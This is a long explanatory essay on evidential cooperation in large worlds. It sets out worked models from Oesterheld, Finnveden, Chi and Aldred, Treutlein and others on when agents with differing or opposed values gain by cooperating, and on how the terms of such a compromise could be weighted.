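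In a large universe, a single act can benefit an enormous number of agents if they share the same values. For example, a paperclip made anywhere benefits every agent who wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent can therefore gain from the acts of billions of strangers, so a tiny influence on each of them might seem enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

One worry is that this reasoning amounts to betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Oesterheld replies that in his example of a billion agents, each 1% more likely to cooperate, many additional cooperators are almost certain if the agents decide mostly independently. He compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue, which almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones. This reply fails if the 1% instead reflects a 1% chance that all billion agents reason exactly as the person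 deciding does and a 99% chance that none of them do. She could then expect the same number of additional cooperators, but she would be making a long-shot bet.

The larger problem is that strangers are not the only agents whose decisions are linked to hers. If many agents share her values, her cooperation is evidence that they will cooperate too, and each one who does gives up something that she also values. For a paperclip maximiser, that means fewer paperclips from other paperclip maximisers all over the universe. The paperclips she gives up herself are negligible by comparison. (In the donation game this cost was absent, because every player cared about a different bank account.)

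Doubling the population doubles both this cost and the benefit from strangers, and halving her influence on everyone halves both. So in a large enough universe, the decision depends on how her influence on agents with other values compares with her influence on agents who share her own, and hardly at all on the absolute size of her influence.

### When two groups can both gain

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives the exact condition for two groups, starting with two people, Alice and Bob. Each considers following the same method for finding an arrangement that benefits both. Let cAB be how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to follow the method if she does, and let cBA be how much more likely Bob thinks Alice is to follow it if he does. When Alice does her part in the arrangement, she loses lA and Bob gains gB. When Bob does his part, he loses lB and Alice gains gA. Alice benefits if cAB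 × gA > lA, and Bob benefits if cBA × gB > lB.

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send her any amount he likes, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. Alice benefits if Bob's part is to send more than $2, while Bob benefits if it is to send less than $2.50. At $2.33, which Finnveden considers the most natural choice because it treats them equally, each expects to gain about 17 cents. (How agents who can't communicate would settle on one amount is a separate problem.)

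More generally, suppose Bob can multiply both lB and gA by any positive factor k, so that he does more or less of the same thing. The two conditions are then

k × cAB × gA / lA > 1 and cBA × gB / (k × lB) > 1.

If both are true, the product of the two left-hand sides is also above 1, and k cancels out of the product. The reverse holds too, because Bob can always choose k to make the two sides equal, and if their product is above 1, each of them must then be above 1. So a mutually beneficial deal exists exactly when

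(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (lA × lB) > 1.

Finnveden applies this to a paperclip maximiser, Alice, and a staple maximiser, Bob, in different parts of the universe. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far below 1. To benefit, Alice would need Bob to make more than ten paperclips for each one she gave up, but Bob would lose out if he made more than 0.6.

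Now suppose there are nA paperclip maximisers in Alice's position and nB staple maximisers in Bob's, and both numbers are huge. Let cAA be each paperclip maximiser's influence on the others who share her values, and let cBB be the same for staple maximisers. If Alice follows the method, she should expect cAB × nB more staple maximisers to do their part, but also cAA × nA more paperclip maximisers to do theirs. She benefits if

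cAB × nB × gA > cAA × nA × lA,

and Bob benefits if

cBA × nA × gB > cBB × nB × lB.

If either side can adjust how much it does, the previous argument applies again. The numbers of agents cancel, and a deal exists exactly when

(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (cAA × cBB × lA × lB) > 1.

With an influence of 0.1 between the groups and 0.2 within each, the paperclip and staple case gives 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, so a deal exists. The influence between the groups is the same as before, but an isolated Alice weighs it against complete control over her own paperclips, while a member of a vast group weighs it against an influence of only 0.2 on the others in it.

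If the two groups are the same size, both benefit when each staple maximiser gives up between two and three staples for every paperclip that each paperclip maximiser gives up. For example, suppose the rate is 2.5 staples per paperclip and each group has a million agents. If Alice, a paperclip maximiser, follows the method, she should expect 250,000 more paperclips from staple maximisers and 200,000 fewer from paperclip maximisers. If Bob, a staple maximiser, follows it, he should expect 600,000 more staples from paperclip maximisers and 500,000 fewer from staple maximisers.

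The number of agents in each group cancels out because the terms of the deal can change to compensate. With twice as many staple maximisers, each would have to give up only between 1 and 1.5 staples per paperclip. But this only works if both groups agree about the numbers. Finnveden points out that agents may take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common. If each group thinks it is twice as numerous as the other, each expects half as much help relative to its own sacrifice. These two halvings multiply the result by a quarter, so 1.5 becomes about 0.38 and no deal is possible.

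Finnveden expects the influence part of the formula, (cAB × cBA)/(cAA × cBB), to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, since agents generally have more influence on those who resemble them. An evidential decision theorist who thinks that many AIs but few humans share her decision theory might have more influence on the average AI than on the average human. But those AIs would expect correspondingly little influence on humans, so he thinks the product should still be below 1. He has not proved this, and the terms are the agents' own beliefs, which might be inconsistent with each other. In his example the influence part is 0.25, so the ratio of gains to losses, (gA × gB)/(lA × lB), has to be above 4, and it is 6.

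The derivation also assumes that members of a group are all in the same position and that everyone knows these quantities, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Finnveden thinks cooperation could survive considerable variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find. He also gives the agents only two options, following the method or pursuing their own values, and acknowledges that they might look for another form of cooperation that suits them better.

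### A million agents with many different values

Chi and Aldred reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which cooperators help everyone instead of one other group. Each of a million agents shares her values with 1% of them, counting herself, and is indifferent to what the rest want. She can defect, producing $1 worth of what she values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value divided equally among all million. Her decision raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 otherwise.

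If she defects, her values receive $1 from her and about $20 from like-minded agents who also defect, for a total of about $21. Each cooperator contributes only 3 cents to her values, because only 1% of the population holds them. If she cooperates, her values receive 3 cents from her, about 60 cents from like-minded agents, and $29.70 from the 990 additional cooperators she can expect among agents with other values. The total is about $30, so she should cooperate.

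Chi and Aldred note that many people at first think such small influences must favour defection. Reducing both influences in the model shows when they are right.

| Population | Influence on like-minded agents | Influence on others | Her values receive if she defects | Her values receive if she cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21 | $30 |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
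| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 1 billion | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $201 | $303 |

In the third row, her influence is so weak that most of the money depends directly on her own action, so she should keep the dollar. With a billion agents, the same weak influence is enough to favor cooperation, because the dollar is again a small part of the total. She should also keep the dollar if too few agents share her values. With only 100 such agents among the million, and influence as strong as in the first row, her values would receive $1.20 if she defected and 30 cents if she cooperated.

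If the population is so large that her own dollar doesn't matter, she should cooperate when 3 × [f + (1 − f) × r] > 1, where f is the fraction of agents who share her values and r is her influence on the others divided by her influence on like-minded agents. When f is 1%, r must be above about 0.33. This is the same as the two-agent threshold for m = 3 and θ = 0, with r in place of p.

In this model, cooperation is more attractive when more agents share her values. With r = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.92 if 1% of agents share them and 1.11 if 10% do. Cooperators divide their $3 among everyone, so more of it goes to her values when more agents hold them. If more than a third of agents do, she should cooperate even if she has no influence on anyone, since over $1 of her own $3 goes to her values.

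Chi and Aldred acknowledge that in other models a larger like-minded fraction makes cooperation less worthwhile. This happens when there are two groups and cooperators make only the other group's good, producing three units of it for each unit of their own they give up. With r = 0.5, a member of a group that makes up half the population expects to gain 1.5 times what she loses. At 60% of the population she breaks even, and at 75% she gains half what she loses, because a large group gives up a lot and only a small one helps it in return. In Finnveden's model the fraction makes no difference, because the smaller group can do more per member. Knowing how common one's values are therefore helps little without also knowing who benefits from cooperation and whether the terms can change.

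### Opposed groups in a large universe

In both large-world models, agents are indifferent to the goods that others want. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size dislike each other's goods to the same degree, θ, and can each make m units of the other's good in place of one of their own. A member of either group should cooperate if

(influence on the other group)/(influence on her own group) > (1 + θm)/(m + θ).

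The right-hand side is again the two-agent threshold, so the earlier table applies with relative influence in place of p. With influences of 0.1 and 0.2, relative influence is 0.5, and for m = 3 cooperation benefits one's own values only if θ is below 0.2. However large m is, θ must be below 0.5.

The deal between paperclip and staple maximisers is even more fragile. If each group counts a unit of the other's product as a loss of θ, Alice loses 1 + 6θ when she makes six staples instead of a paperclip, and Bob gains 6 + θ. When Bob makes a paperclip instead of a staple, he loses 1 + θ and Alice gains 1 + θ. The formula now gives 0.25 × (6 + θ)/(1 + 6θ), which is 1.5 at θ = 0, 1.16 at θ = 0.05 and 0.95 at θ = 0.1. At θ = 0.1, each group would give up one unit of its own product to prevent ten of the other's, and they are already too opposed for this deal.

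Finnveden chose 0.1 and 0.2 only to illustrate the formula, and the real size of such influences is disputed. But the example shows how a weak link can rule out cooperation that would benefit both sides. With a relative influence of 0.5, making each other's goods with m = 3 is worthwhile only if θ is below 0.2, and switching to a shared good worth 0.4 is worthwhile only if θ is above 0.8. When θ is between 0.2 and 0.8, both groups would be better off if everyone cooperated in either way than if everyone defected, but each member should expect to lose by cooperating.

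## Do agents with opposed values reason alike?

In a large universe, cooperating with opponents advances an agent's own values only if her influence on them is not much weaker than her influence on agents who share her values. If decisions followed from values alone, she would have no influence on her opponents. The case for cooperation therefore assumes that agents who want incompatible things may still decide in the same way.

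### One decision theory for any goal

A decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue goals, not which goals to have. A paperclip maximiser, a miser and a moral philosopher can all follow the instruction "choose the act that you should expect to do best by your own values, given that you choose it". Oesterheld relies on this independence when he argues that our decisions are correlated with those of agents whose values differ from ours. He is responding to the worry that an agent might be correlated only with near-copies of herself, who would mostly share her values, so she would have little reason to compromise with them. He replies that evidential decision theory, for instance, is compatible with a very large range of minds, because it does not specify what an agent values or how she calculates the probabilities it uses.

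He is cautious about how much this proves because decision theorists have not agreed on a formal account of how such agents should reason. His point about probabilities also counts against his own position, since two evidentialists who estimate probabilities differently may reach different decisions. The more kinds of mind a theory allows, the less two agents have in common just because they both accept it.

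Identical agents can want conflicting things, as Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Two nationalists who live in rival countries may both believe "my country right or wrong". If each thinks of her goal as the good of "my country", their minds can be identical in every detail, even though "my" refers to a different country for each. The players in the donation game are similar, since each wants money in "my" account. When agents have goals of this kind, copying one exactly creates a rival, so we can't judge how far two agents' goals conflict from how closely their minds match.

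The bell creatures are different because their goals don't refer to themselves. One wants more ringing and the other wants less, so something in their minds must differ. The difference could be as small as a plus or minus sign in otherwise identical machinery, in which case the two would reason alike about everything except which outcomes to prefer. But real minds may not keep their values separate from the rest of their reasoning. The independence of decision theory and values shows that opposed agents can reason alike, but how many do depends on how minds come to have both.

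### Acting for a reason

People are good at judging which decisions are correlated. Oesterheld imagines that Anna is wounded in the right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob is later wounded in the left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm with his right hand, not to bandage Anna. Anna can judge this even better than an observer, because she knows that she applied the bandage to stop the bleeding. She can take her act as evidence that other people who are bleeding will bandage their wounds, but not that people in general like to put bandages on things.

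Oesterheld draws a general rule from this. If an agent acts only because of some reason, her act is no evidence about agents who don't know of that reason or don't care about it. This applies to superrationality too. A player who cooperates because she accepts Hofstadter's argument learns nothing from her choice about players who reject it, and Oesterheld says it would be fruitless to cooperate in this way with nineteen people who make fun of superrationality at every opportunity. Two agents who think alike about physics, farming and chess still have no relevant influence on each other's choices unless they also respond alike to the argument for cooperating.

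Oddly, the rule implies that an agent who helps an opponent has better evidence about agents with opposed values if she has no sympathy for the opponent's cause. Suppose a lover of wilderness helps a distant lover of art, partly because she is fond of painting. Her choice is then weak evidence about agents who would have to help a cause they dislike, because she may have helped only out of fondness for painting. Without that fondness, she could be fairly sure that she acted on the superrational argument, which the opponent can follow as well as she can.

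Under this rule, two agents who use exactly the same procedure may still decide differently if one of them minds the other's good much more, and this can break the link between their choices. Suppose each can make three units of the other's good in place of one of her own, and each at first estimates her influence on the other at 0.7. One has a θ of 0.25, so she should cooperate only if her influence is at least 0.54. The other has a θ of 0.75 and needs an influence of at least 0.87. At their initial estimates, the first would therefore cooperate and the second would defect. If the first agent knows this, she can see that her estimate of 0.7 was a mistake, because the other will defect whatever she does. She should then defect too.

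### Why Dennis can't exempt himself

Oesterheld's rule also explains why Dennis fails, the player who wanted everyone to cooperate except himself. He exempts himself because it benefits him, and none of the other players care about that. They share only the general form of his reasoning, which is to exempt oneself for one's own benefit, so his decision is evidence that they will exempt themselves rather than him.

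A policy can spread through shared reasoning only if the reasons for adopting it appeal equally to agents whatever their values. Someone who loves bells can't conclude that rational agents everywhere should ring them, since her reasons for wanting this mean nothing to an agent who hates the noise. The policy "cooperate, unless your cause is the most important one" names no particular value, but it fails too, because most agents with a cause could claim the exception. Oesterheld's suggestion is to help other agents' goals whenever this advances them far more than it sets back one's own. It meets the condition because it applies regardless of whose goals they are.

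### A closer link to those who agree

None of this shows that an agent is as correlated with her opponents as with her allies. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AIs do, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences.

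In a large universe, cooperation depends on the ratio between an agent's influence on those who share her values and her influence on those who don't, so DiGiovanni's model can undermine cooperation without reducing the second influence to zero. Suppose the first is ten times the second. Two equally large groups that are indifferent to each other's goods then gain from an exchange only if each agent can produce more than ten units of the other group's good for every unit of her own she gives up. If the groups instead dislike each other's goods at θ = 0.05, she must be able to produce about twenty. Once θ reaches 0.1, no amount is enough. Even a mild dislike can therefore rule out this kind of exchange if DiGiovanni is right about how agents' decisions are linked.

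Jim Buhler gives one argument for expecting such a pattern in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he says an earlier text by DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler accepts that people should in theory practise ECL, but he thinks its defenders underestimate what it takes for one agent's decision to be evidence of another's. The two agents need compatible decision theories. They also need to process information in similar enough ways, and to have met compatible evidence, to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are linked.

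He argues that when two agents do meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. A common origin also shapes what agents value, so an agent's decisions should be linked mostly to those of agents whose values resemble her own. Her partners will therefore not be a representative sample of everyone who accepts superrationality.

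He illustrates the first step with Alice, who plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. One opponent is Alice as she was before lunch, and the other is a superrational agent picked at random from the whole multiverse, with no common origin. Her decision is surely better evidence about what her earlier self chooses than about what the random agent chooses. But he adds that even this link is fragile. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it, so versions of her on different days may not decide alike.

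The comparison of Alice with her earlier self is persuasive, but Buhler's point about fragility supports his conclusion less than he suggests. If moods and accidents weaken all of Alice's links equally, her influence on like-minded agents relative to her influence on the rest doesn't change. Her relative influence on the rest is lower if whatever makes agents decide alike also makes them value the same things. Buhler offers this claim as a prior to hold until better evidence arrives, and warns that he asserts his views in the piece more strongly than he holds them.

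A common origin doesn't guarantee common values either. Rebecca and Christopher, who planned to fund opposite sides of the gun debate, could have grown up in the same town and learned to argue from the same teachers. If origin is what links decisions, an agent's closest links to people who disagree with her will be to people like these, from her own kind of society. Many of them may actively oppose her on some questions, where a random alien might be indifferent. They are also more likely than an alien to want some of the same things that she wants. As the opponents share more of their background, then, a switch to something that both sides value looks more promising compared with making each other's contested goods. (Whether an agent could find out what her partners want is a further doubt, and Buhler rests much of his case on it.)

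### Choosing whether to compromise at all

The most direct answer to this objection is that an agent isn't choosing between particular projects. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, discuss the problem that distant agents have very different options. One might be able to build an observatory and another to spare some animals, so it is unclear which act by one corresponds to which act by the other. Finnveden also raises this difficulty. Chi and Aldred mention unpublished work according to which the problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but their own best guess is that it isn't.

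They are optimistic because they think agents can make a more abstract choice, which is whether to commit from now on to benefiting the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This is supposed to be a natural option that many different agents will notice. Agents must also be able to make such a commitment and be in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. If all this is true, one agent's commitment is evidence that others will commit too, however different their later opportunities are.

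The same idea can be used to argue against the claim that values and decisions are correlated. At this level of abstraction, someone who values art and someone who wants to reduce suffering both ask, "Should I compromise with agents who want something else?" The question has the same form as the nationalist's "my country". Neither agent has to think about art or suffering to answer it, so their different feelings about these things are less likely to lead them to different answers.

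But even the most abstract version of the question has to include how much each agent minds the other's gains. If one agent would lose little by a compromise and the other would lose a great deal, they can't treat the decision as the same for both. Abstraction therefore helps opposed agents less than agents whose values merely differ, unless the opposed agents are opposed to about the same degree and know it.

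In another objection, a reader replying below Chi and Aldred's text doubts that people can make the abstract commitment, which he calls a huge crux for how far ECL matters. Intending now to help others' values doesn't ensure that one's future self will help them. If he later chooses to do something far better for other agents' values than for his own, that choice is evidence about how agents like him decide in similar situations. It may not be evidence that anyone else is keeping a general commitment, because he knows that he doesn't simply maximise everybody's values.

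He could try to change himself instead, for example by spending time among people who hold other values. That is a cruder step than the commitment Chi and Aldred describe, and he would be wary of irreversibly changing his values based on an argument he might later reject. The step he chose would also be specific to him, so fewer distant agents would be deciding about anything similar.

This seems to me to be a serious difficulty for human beings, who can't bind themselves by an act of will.

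Agents who could rewrite their own motives, or who already choose by general policies, would find it easier to keep to an abstract choice. For everyone else, the claim that the relevant choice is abstract depends on whether they can keep to it later, when they see the particular sacrifices it requires.

Chi and Aldred also allow that decision-making may fall into separate clusters, so that an agent has influence only within her own cluster. Opposed agents can still cooperate if they share a cluster, but Buhler's argument applies again if each cluster formed around a common origin. The dispute has changed little since DiGiovanni's essay. CLR's *Overview* of research on ECL has no heading later than 2025, and CLR says there that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

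### Could cooperating make an opponent defect?

So far the worry has been that an agent's influence on her opponents is too weak. Negative influence would be worse, because her cooperation would make theirs less likely. She would then make the usual sacrifice by cooperating and lose some of the help she might have had.

Oesterheld thinks that negative correlations between agents' decisions are rare. Suppose you believe that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about superrational cooperation decide to cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, cooperates. The natural response is to raise your estimate slightly. If that agent's decision were negatively correlated with the others', you would have to lower your estimate instead. A few agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason why evolution would make them common.

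An agent might try to make its decisions negatively correlated with others' decisions, hoping to defect while everyone else cooperates. Oesterheld replies that the agent would apparently have to find out what the others decide and then do the reverse, which is hard to do at a distance. It would also be committing itself to cooperate when they defect. If it always defects instead, its decision isn't correlated with anyone's. Modifying itself also gives the agent no new power. If its decisions were uncorrelated with the others' beforehand, it could simply have defected. If they were positively correlated, its decision to modify itself is evidence that the others are modifying themselves for the same purpose.

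There is also a mathematical limit on how negative the links in a population can be. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Among three agents, A may always do the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, but then A and C always do the same. For n agents, Oesterheld gives a lower bound of −1/(4(n − 1)) on the average covariance between pairs, where covariance measures how far two choices tend to vary together. The bound follows from the fact that the total number of cooperators can't have a negative variance. That variance is the sum of the n individual variances, each at most 1/4, and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If c is the average covariance, then

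n/4 + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, so c ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

The average covariance can be no lower than −0.25 with two agents, about −0.013 with twenty, and practically zero with a million. It can be as high as +0.25 in a population of any size.

The bound means that if all n agents are equally likely to cooperate, the average influence of one agent on another can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), or −1 in total over the other n − 1 agents. On average, then, an agent's cooperation can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, however many agents there are, but with positive links it can raise that number by up to n − 1. In the donation game, losing one cooperator would add $2 to the $5 cost of sending C. Oesterheld suggests that this is a reason to act as if positive links predominate, because an agent's choice matters far more if they do. He admits that the argument may fail, depending on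 how likely she thinks each pattern of links is.

The bound applies only to the average covariance over all pairs, so it is compatible with a perfectly negative link between every pair of opponents. For example, twenty agents could be split into two camps of ten, where everyone in a camp always makes the same choice and the two camps always make opposite choices. Each agent then has perfect positive links with nine others and perfect negative links with ten, and the average covariance is exactly the lowest that the bound allows.

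Cooperation would badly harm an agent's own values in such a population. Suppose each agent can make one unit of her own camp's good or three of the other's, and θ is 0.5. If she cooperates, her camp makes 30 units of the opponents' good and the opponents make another 10, an outcome worth −20 to her. If she defects, her camp makes 10 units of its own good and the opponents add another 30, an outcome worth 40.

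Opposed values alone would not produce this pattern. Suppose that the forester and the astronomer each control a hill on their own world. If both follow their own values, the forester plants a forest and the astronomer builds an observatory. If both cooperate, the forester builds an observatory and the astronomer plants a forest. An observer who recorded only what stood on the hills would find a perfect negative correlation, because the two never build the same thing. Yet they make the same decision each time, either to serve themselves or to serve each other. The case for cooperating depends on how their decisions correlate, rather than on what they build.

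A belief in negative links also tends to make itself false. Armstrong considers two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both believe that they will choose differently. Each then expects the other to cooperate if she defects and to defect if she cooperates, so both defect and have therefore chosen alike. If they both believe that they will choose alike, they both cooperate and the belief comes true. Armstrong calls this second kind of belief a self-confirming linking. His argument concerns players who share the belief and act on it, so it doesn't rule out a negative link that neither player suspects.

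Conflicts over terms can also look like negative links. Suppose Alice will accept an exchange only if she gets more than $2 and Bob only if he pays less than $2.50, and both work out the amount by the same reasoning. An onlooker who doesn't yet know the result thinks the amount is equally likely to be $1, $2.33 or $4. Alice would accept the last two and Bob the first two, so when the onlooker hears that Alice has accepted, the chance that Bob has too falls from two in three to one in two. But Alice knows the amount before she accepts, so she learns nothing more about Bob from her own acceptance, and the onlooker's correlation gives her no reason to refuse.

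### How people treat their own choices

Hofstadter's 1983 trial on his friends was an early attempt to see whether real people reason this way. By Oesterheld's rule, his friends' defections matter to anyone considering cooperating on superrational grounds. They suggest that many clever people who hear the argument, or could construct it, are not moved by it, and that a cooperator's choice is no evidence about what such people will choose.

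The trial can't show much more than that, because it recorded only what people chose, and the same choice can have several causes. Someone may cooperate out of kindness, or may defect despite believing that the others will probably choose as she does, because she is a causal decision theorist and thinks the correlation irrelevant. The friend who cooperated after flipping a coin got no evidence from his choice about anyone's reasoning. To find out whether people treat their own choices as evidence, an experimenter would also have to ask them what they expect the others to do, and see whether the answer shifts with their own decision. Hofstadter's friends also didn't have opposed values. They competed for money in a game, and presumably none of them thought it bad in itself for another to have some.

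Elections involve real opponents. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, an essay on everyday reasoning, discusses why people vote even though a single vote almost never decides the result. In its account, a voter sees herself as similar to others who share her views and reasons that if she votes, they are more likely to vote too, and together they may win. This is a reconstruction of what voters have in mind, and some may simply feel that voting is a duty. But the reasoning is familiar, and it assumes that a voter's decision is linked to those of her own side.

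The argument for voting leaves out the other side's supporters, who can reason in the same way. Suppose each party has a thousand supporters, and a voter's decision to turn out makes each of her allies 10 percentage points more likely to vote. She should expect about a hundred extra votes for her party. If her decision also makes each opponent 5 percentage points more likely to vote, their votes cancel fifty of those. If the increase is as large for opponents as for allies, all hundred are cancelled and she is left with her own vote. The argument therefore works only to the extent that people are more closely linked to those who agree with them, as DiGiovanni's model would suggest. Voters who find it convincing are assuming, probably without noticing, that their opponents think somewhat differently from them.

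## On what terms does a compromise leave both sides better off?

Distant agents have such different options that it is often unclear which act by one corresponds to which act by another. After deciding to compromise, they must still work out how much each should do for the others.

### Sharing cake without talking

Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players whose decisions are closely linked. Each owns some cake and can send any part of it to the others, but they can't communicate, and they must all send their cake before any arrives. Vera likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, Stella likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and Eve likes both equally. They know each other's tastes, and each player's enjoyment is proportional to how much cake she gets.

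| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | She owns | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
| Stella | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

Causal decision theorists would keep all their cake. But everyone would be better off if Vera ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, Stella with one strawberry and Eve with two vanilla, which would be worth 5, 4 and 2 to them respectively. Infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. To decide whether to send Stella half a strawberry cake, an evidential decision theorist in Vera's position would need a probability for each amount of vanilla that Stella might send in return, and Vera has no clear way to assign those probabilities.

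Oesterheld's solution is for all the agents to adopt the same compromise utility function as their standard for judging acts, so that they needn't match one act with another. Each then does her part in maximising it. Vera may send strawberry while Stella sends vanilla, but both have made the same decision to adopt the function. This is a more definite form of the abstract commitment that Chi and Aldred hope distant agents will make.

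He asks only one thing of this function at first. If every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the function must rank it at least as high. Suppose too that all the agents, and the function itself, follow the standard rules for preferences under uncertainty. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the compromise function ranks prospects exactly as a weighted sum does:

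u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Here uᵢ is agent i's utility function and λᵢ ≥ 0 is its weight. If each agent's utility is a sum of what happens in each region of the universe, so is u*. Each agent can then maximise u* in her own region without knowing what the others are doing in theirs. This doesn't work for someone who cares about average happiness across the universe, because the effect of one more happy person on the average depends on everyone else.

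The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so an agent could give her own values a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0, which would be no compromise.

### Should an agent favour her own values?

Oesterheld argues that an agent who agrees to compromise should not give her own values extra weight. Each of two agents in symmetrical positions might have to choose between 10 units of value for herself and 11 for the other. If both choose to benefit the other, each gets 11, but if both count their own values 20% more than the other's, each gets only 10. Any such bias, however small, can make agents forgo exchanges that would benefit both.

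Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights waste possible gains, but Treutlein (2023) proves something close to it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If utilities add up across regions and each agent can adjust her choices smoothly, all agents must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose instead that two agents each count their own good twice as much as the other's. Each will help until giving up one more unit of her own good would produce only two units of the other's. If both then helped slightly more, each would gain about two units for every unit she gave up, so both would be better off.

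But this argument compares outcomes in which everyone follows the same rule, and a single agent can't count on that if her choices are only weakly correlated with the others'. If a vast universe contains two equally large groups, and an agent has half as much influence on the other group as on her own, she best serves her own values by helping only when the other side gains more than twice what hers loses. She then gives the other side's values half the weight of her own. Oesterheld acknowledges that his arguments often assume perfect correlation, and that assumption makes a large difference here.

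### Who loses under each set of weights?

If the agents still want neutral weights, they could give everyone's utility function equal weight, as Harsanyi proposed. One argument for this is that people would choose it if they didn't yet know which agent they would be. But utility functions have no natural unit. If Stella's values for the two kinds of cake are 4 and 1, then 400 and 100 describe her preferences just as well. With the numbers in the table, equal weights give both strawberry cakes to Stella and all four vanilla cakes to Vera, and Eve gets nothing. If we multiply Stella's numbers by 100, she gets all six cakes.

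A common remedy is to rescale each agent's utility function so that her worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 1. In the cake example, Eve still gets nothing after this rescaling. Oesterheld's own example is a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire. If their preferences count equally, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets very little back, so she would be better off without the compromise.

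Rescaling can also be bad for one of two equally powerful agents. Oesterheld imagines one who cares most about a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, and a second who divides outcomes into good and bad. Most everyday decisions barely change the first agent's score, but they can greatly change the chance of an outcome the second considers good. The compromise therefore serves the second agent nearly all the time, though one of Oesterheld's rules of thumb is to give rare goals special attention when a chance to achieve them arises. If the second agent accepts the scale because it favours her, her acceptance is little evidence that agents it harms will accept it.

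Another method, variance normalisation, rescales utility functions so that each varies equally widely around its average. Oesterheld considers it promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein shows that it can still leave someone worse off. Suppose Ann can give up 1 unit of value to provide Ben with 3, while Ben's only alternative to what he is already doing would cost him 1 unit and Ann 3. If we treat all four combinations of their acts as equally likely, Ann's utility varies exactly as much as Ben's, so the compromise counts their units equally and requires Ann to make the sacrifice. She loses 1 unit, and Ben can't repay her because changing what he does would only hurt them both. Treutlein concludes that a rational player who expects to lose from a compromise will refuse it, so the terms must give everyone a positive expected gain.

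Oesterheld tries to ensure this by choosing weights that give every agent the same expected gain. This still involves comparing utilities between agents, but a mistake in the comparison only changes how they share the gains and doesn't turn anyone's gain into a loss. He also suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources that each value system's supporters contribute. Otherwise an agent may have no reason to join if others who share her values already have.

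Sometimes no set of weights reliably achieves equal gains, or even a gain for everyone. In the cake example, all three players gain about 1.6 on the table's scale if Vera gets about 2.3 vanilla cakes, Stella gets about 1.1 strawberry cakes and Eve gets the rest. But maximizing a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, and likewise for vanilla, so at least one player gets nothing unless there is a tie. Weights of 2 for Vera, 1 for Stella and 4 for Eve produce ties, because strawberry cake then has the same weighted value whether Stella or Eve gets it, and vanilla cake has the same weighted value whether Vera or Eve gets it. With these weights, the sum is 24 when the gains are equal, but also when Eve gets all six cakes or none. Players who can't communicate would not know which of these divisions to aim for.

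The ties arise because each slice is worth as much as the last. Treutlein shows that if the set of achievable results has a strictly curved boundary, as it may when returns diminish, any given best compromise determines exactly what every agent should do. He thinks ties like the ones in the cake example are very unlikely in practice.

### The $2.33 deal

Equalizing gains also requires a baseline to measure them from. This could be what happens if nobody cooperates or what an agent should expect if she defects, the two baselines used for the donation game. Oesterheld also suggests considering how much each agent's participation benefits the others.

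The choice matters even with two people and one currency. In the earlier deal, Alice pays $1 to give Bob $5, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. If Bob's part is to send Alice x dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1 dollars by taking part, and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x. Their expected gains are equal, at about 17 cents each, when x is Finnveden's figure of $2.33.

If both take part, however, Alice ends up $1.33 ahead and Bob $2.67 ahead. To give them equal gains compared with no cooperation, Bob would have to send $3. But he would then expect to do 50 cents worse by taking part than by staying out, so he would refuse.

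Opposed values leave much less room for agreement. If Alice and Bob each count a dollar of the other's gain as a loss of θ dollars, they can both benefit only when θ is below about 0.053. At θ = 0.05, Bob must send between $2.38 and $2.40, and if they split the gain equally, each expects to gain less than a cent. The original payment of $2.33 would leave Alice worse off. Agents who mind each other's gains even this slightly must therefore arrive at almost the same payment, whereas agents who are indifferent to each other's wealth can disagree by 10 or 20 cents about the fair amount and still both benefit.

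### A procedure for finding joint policies

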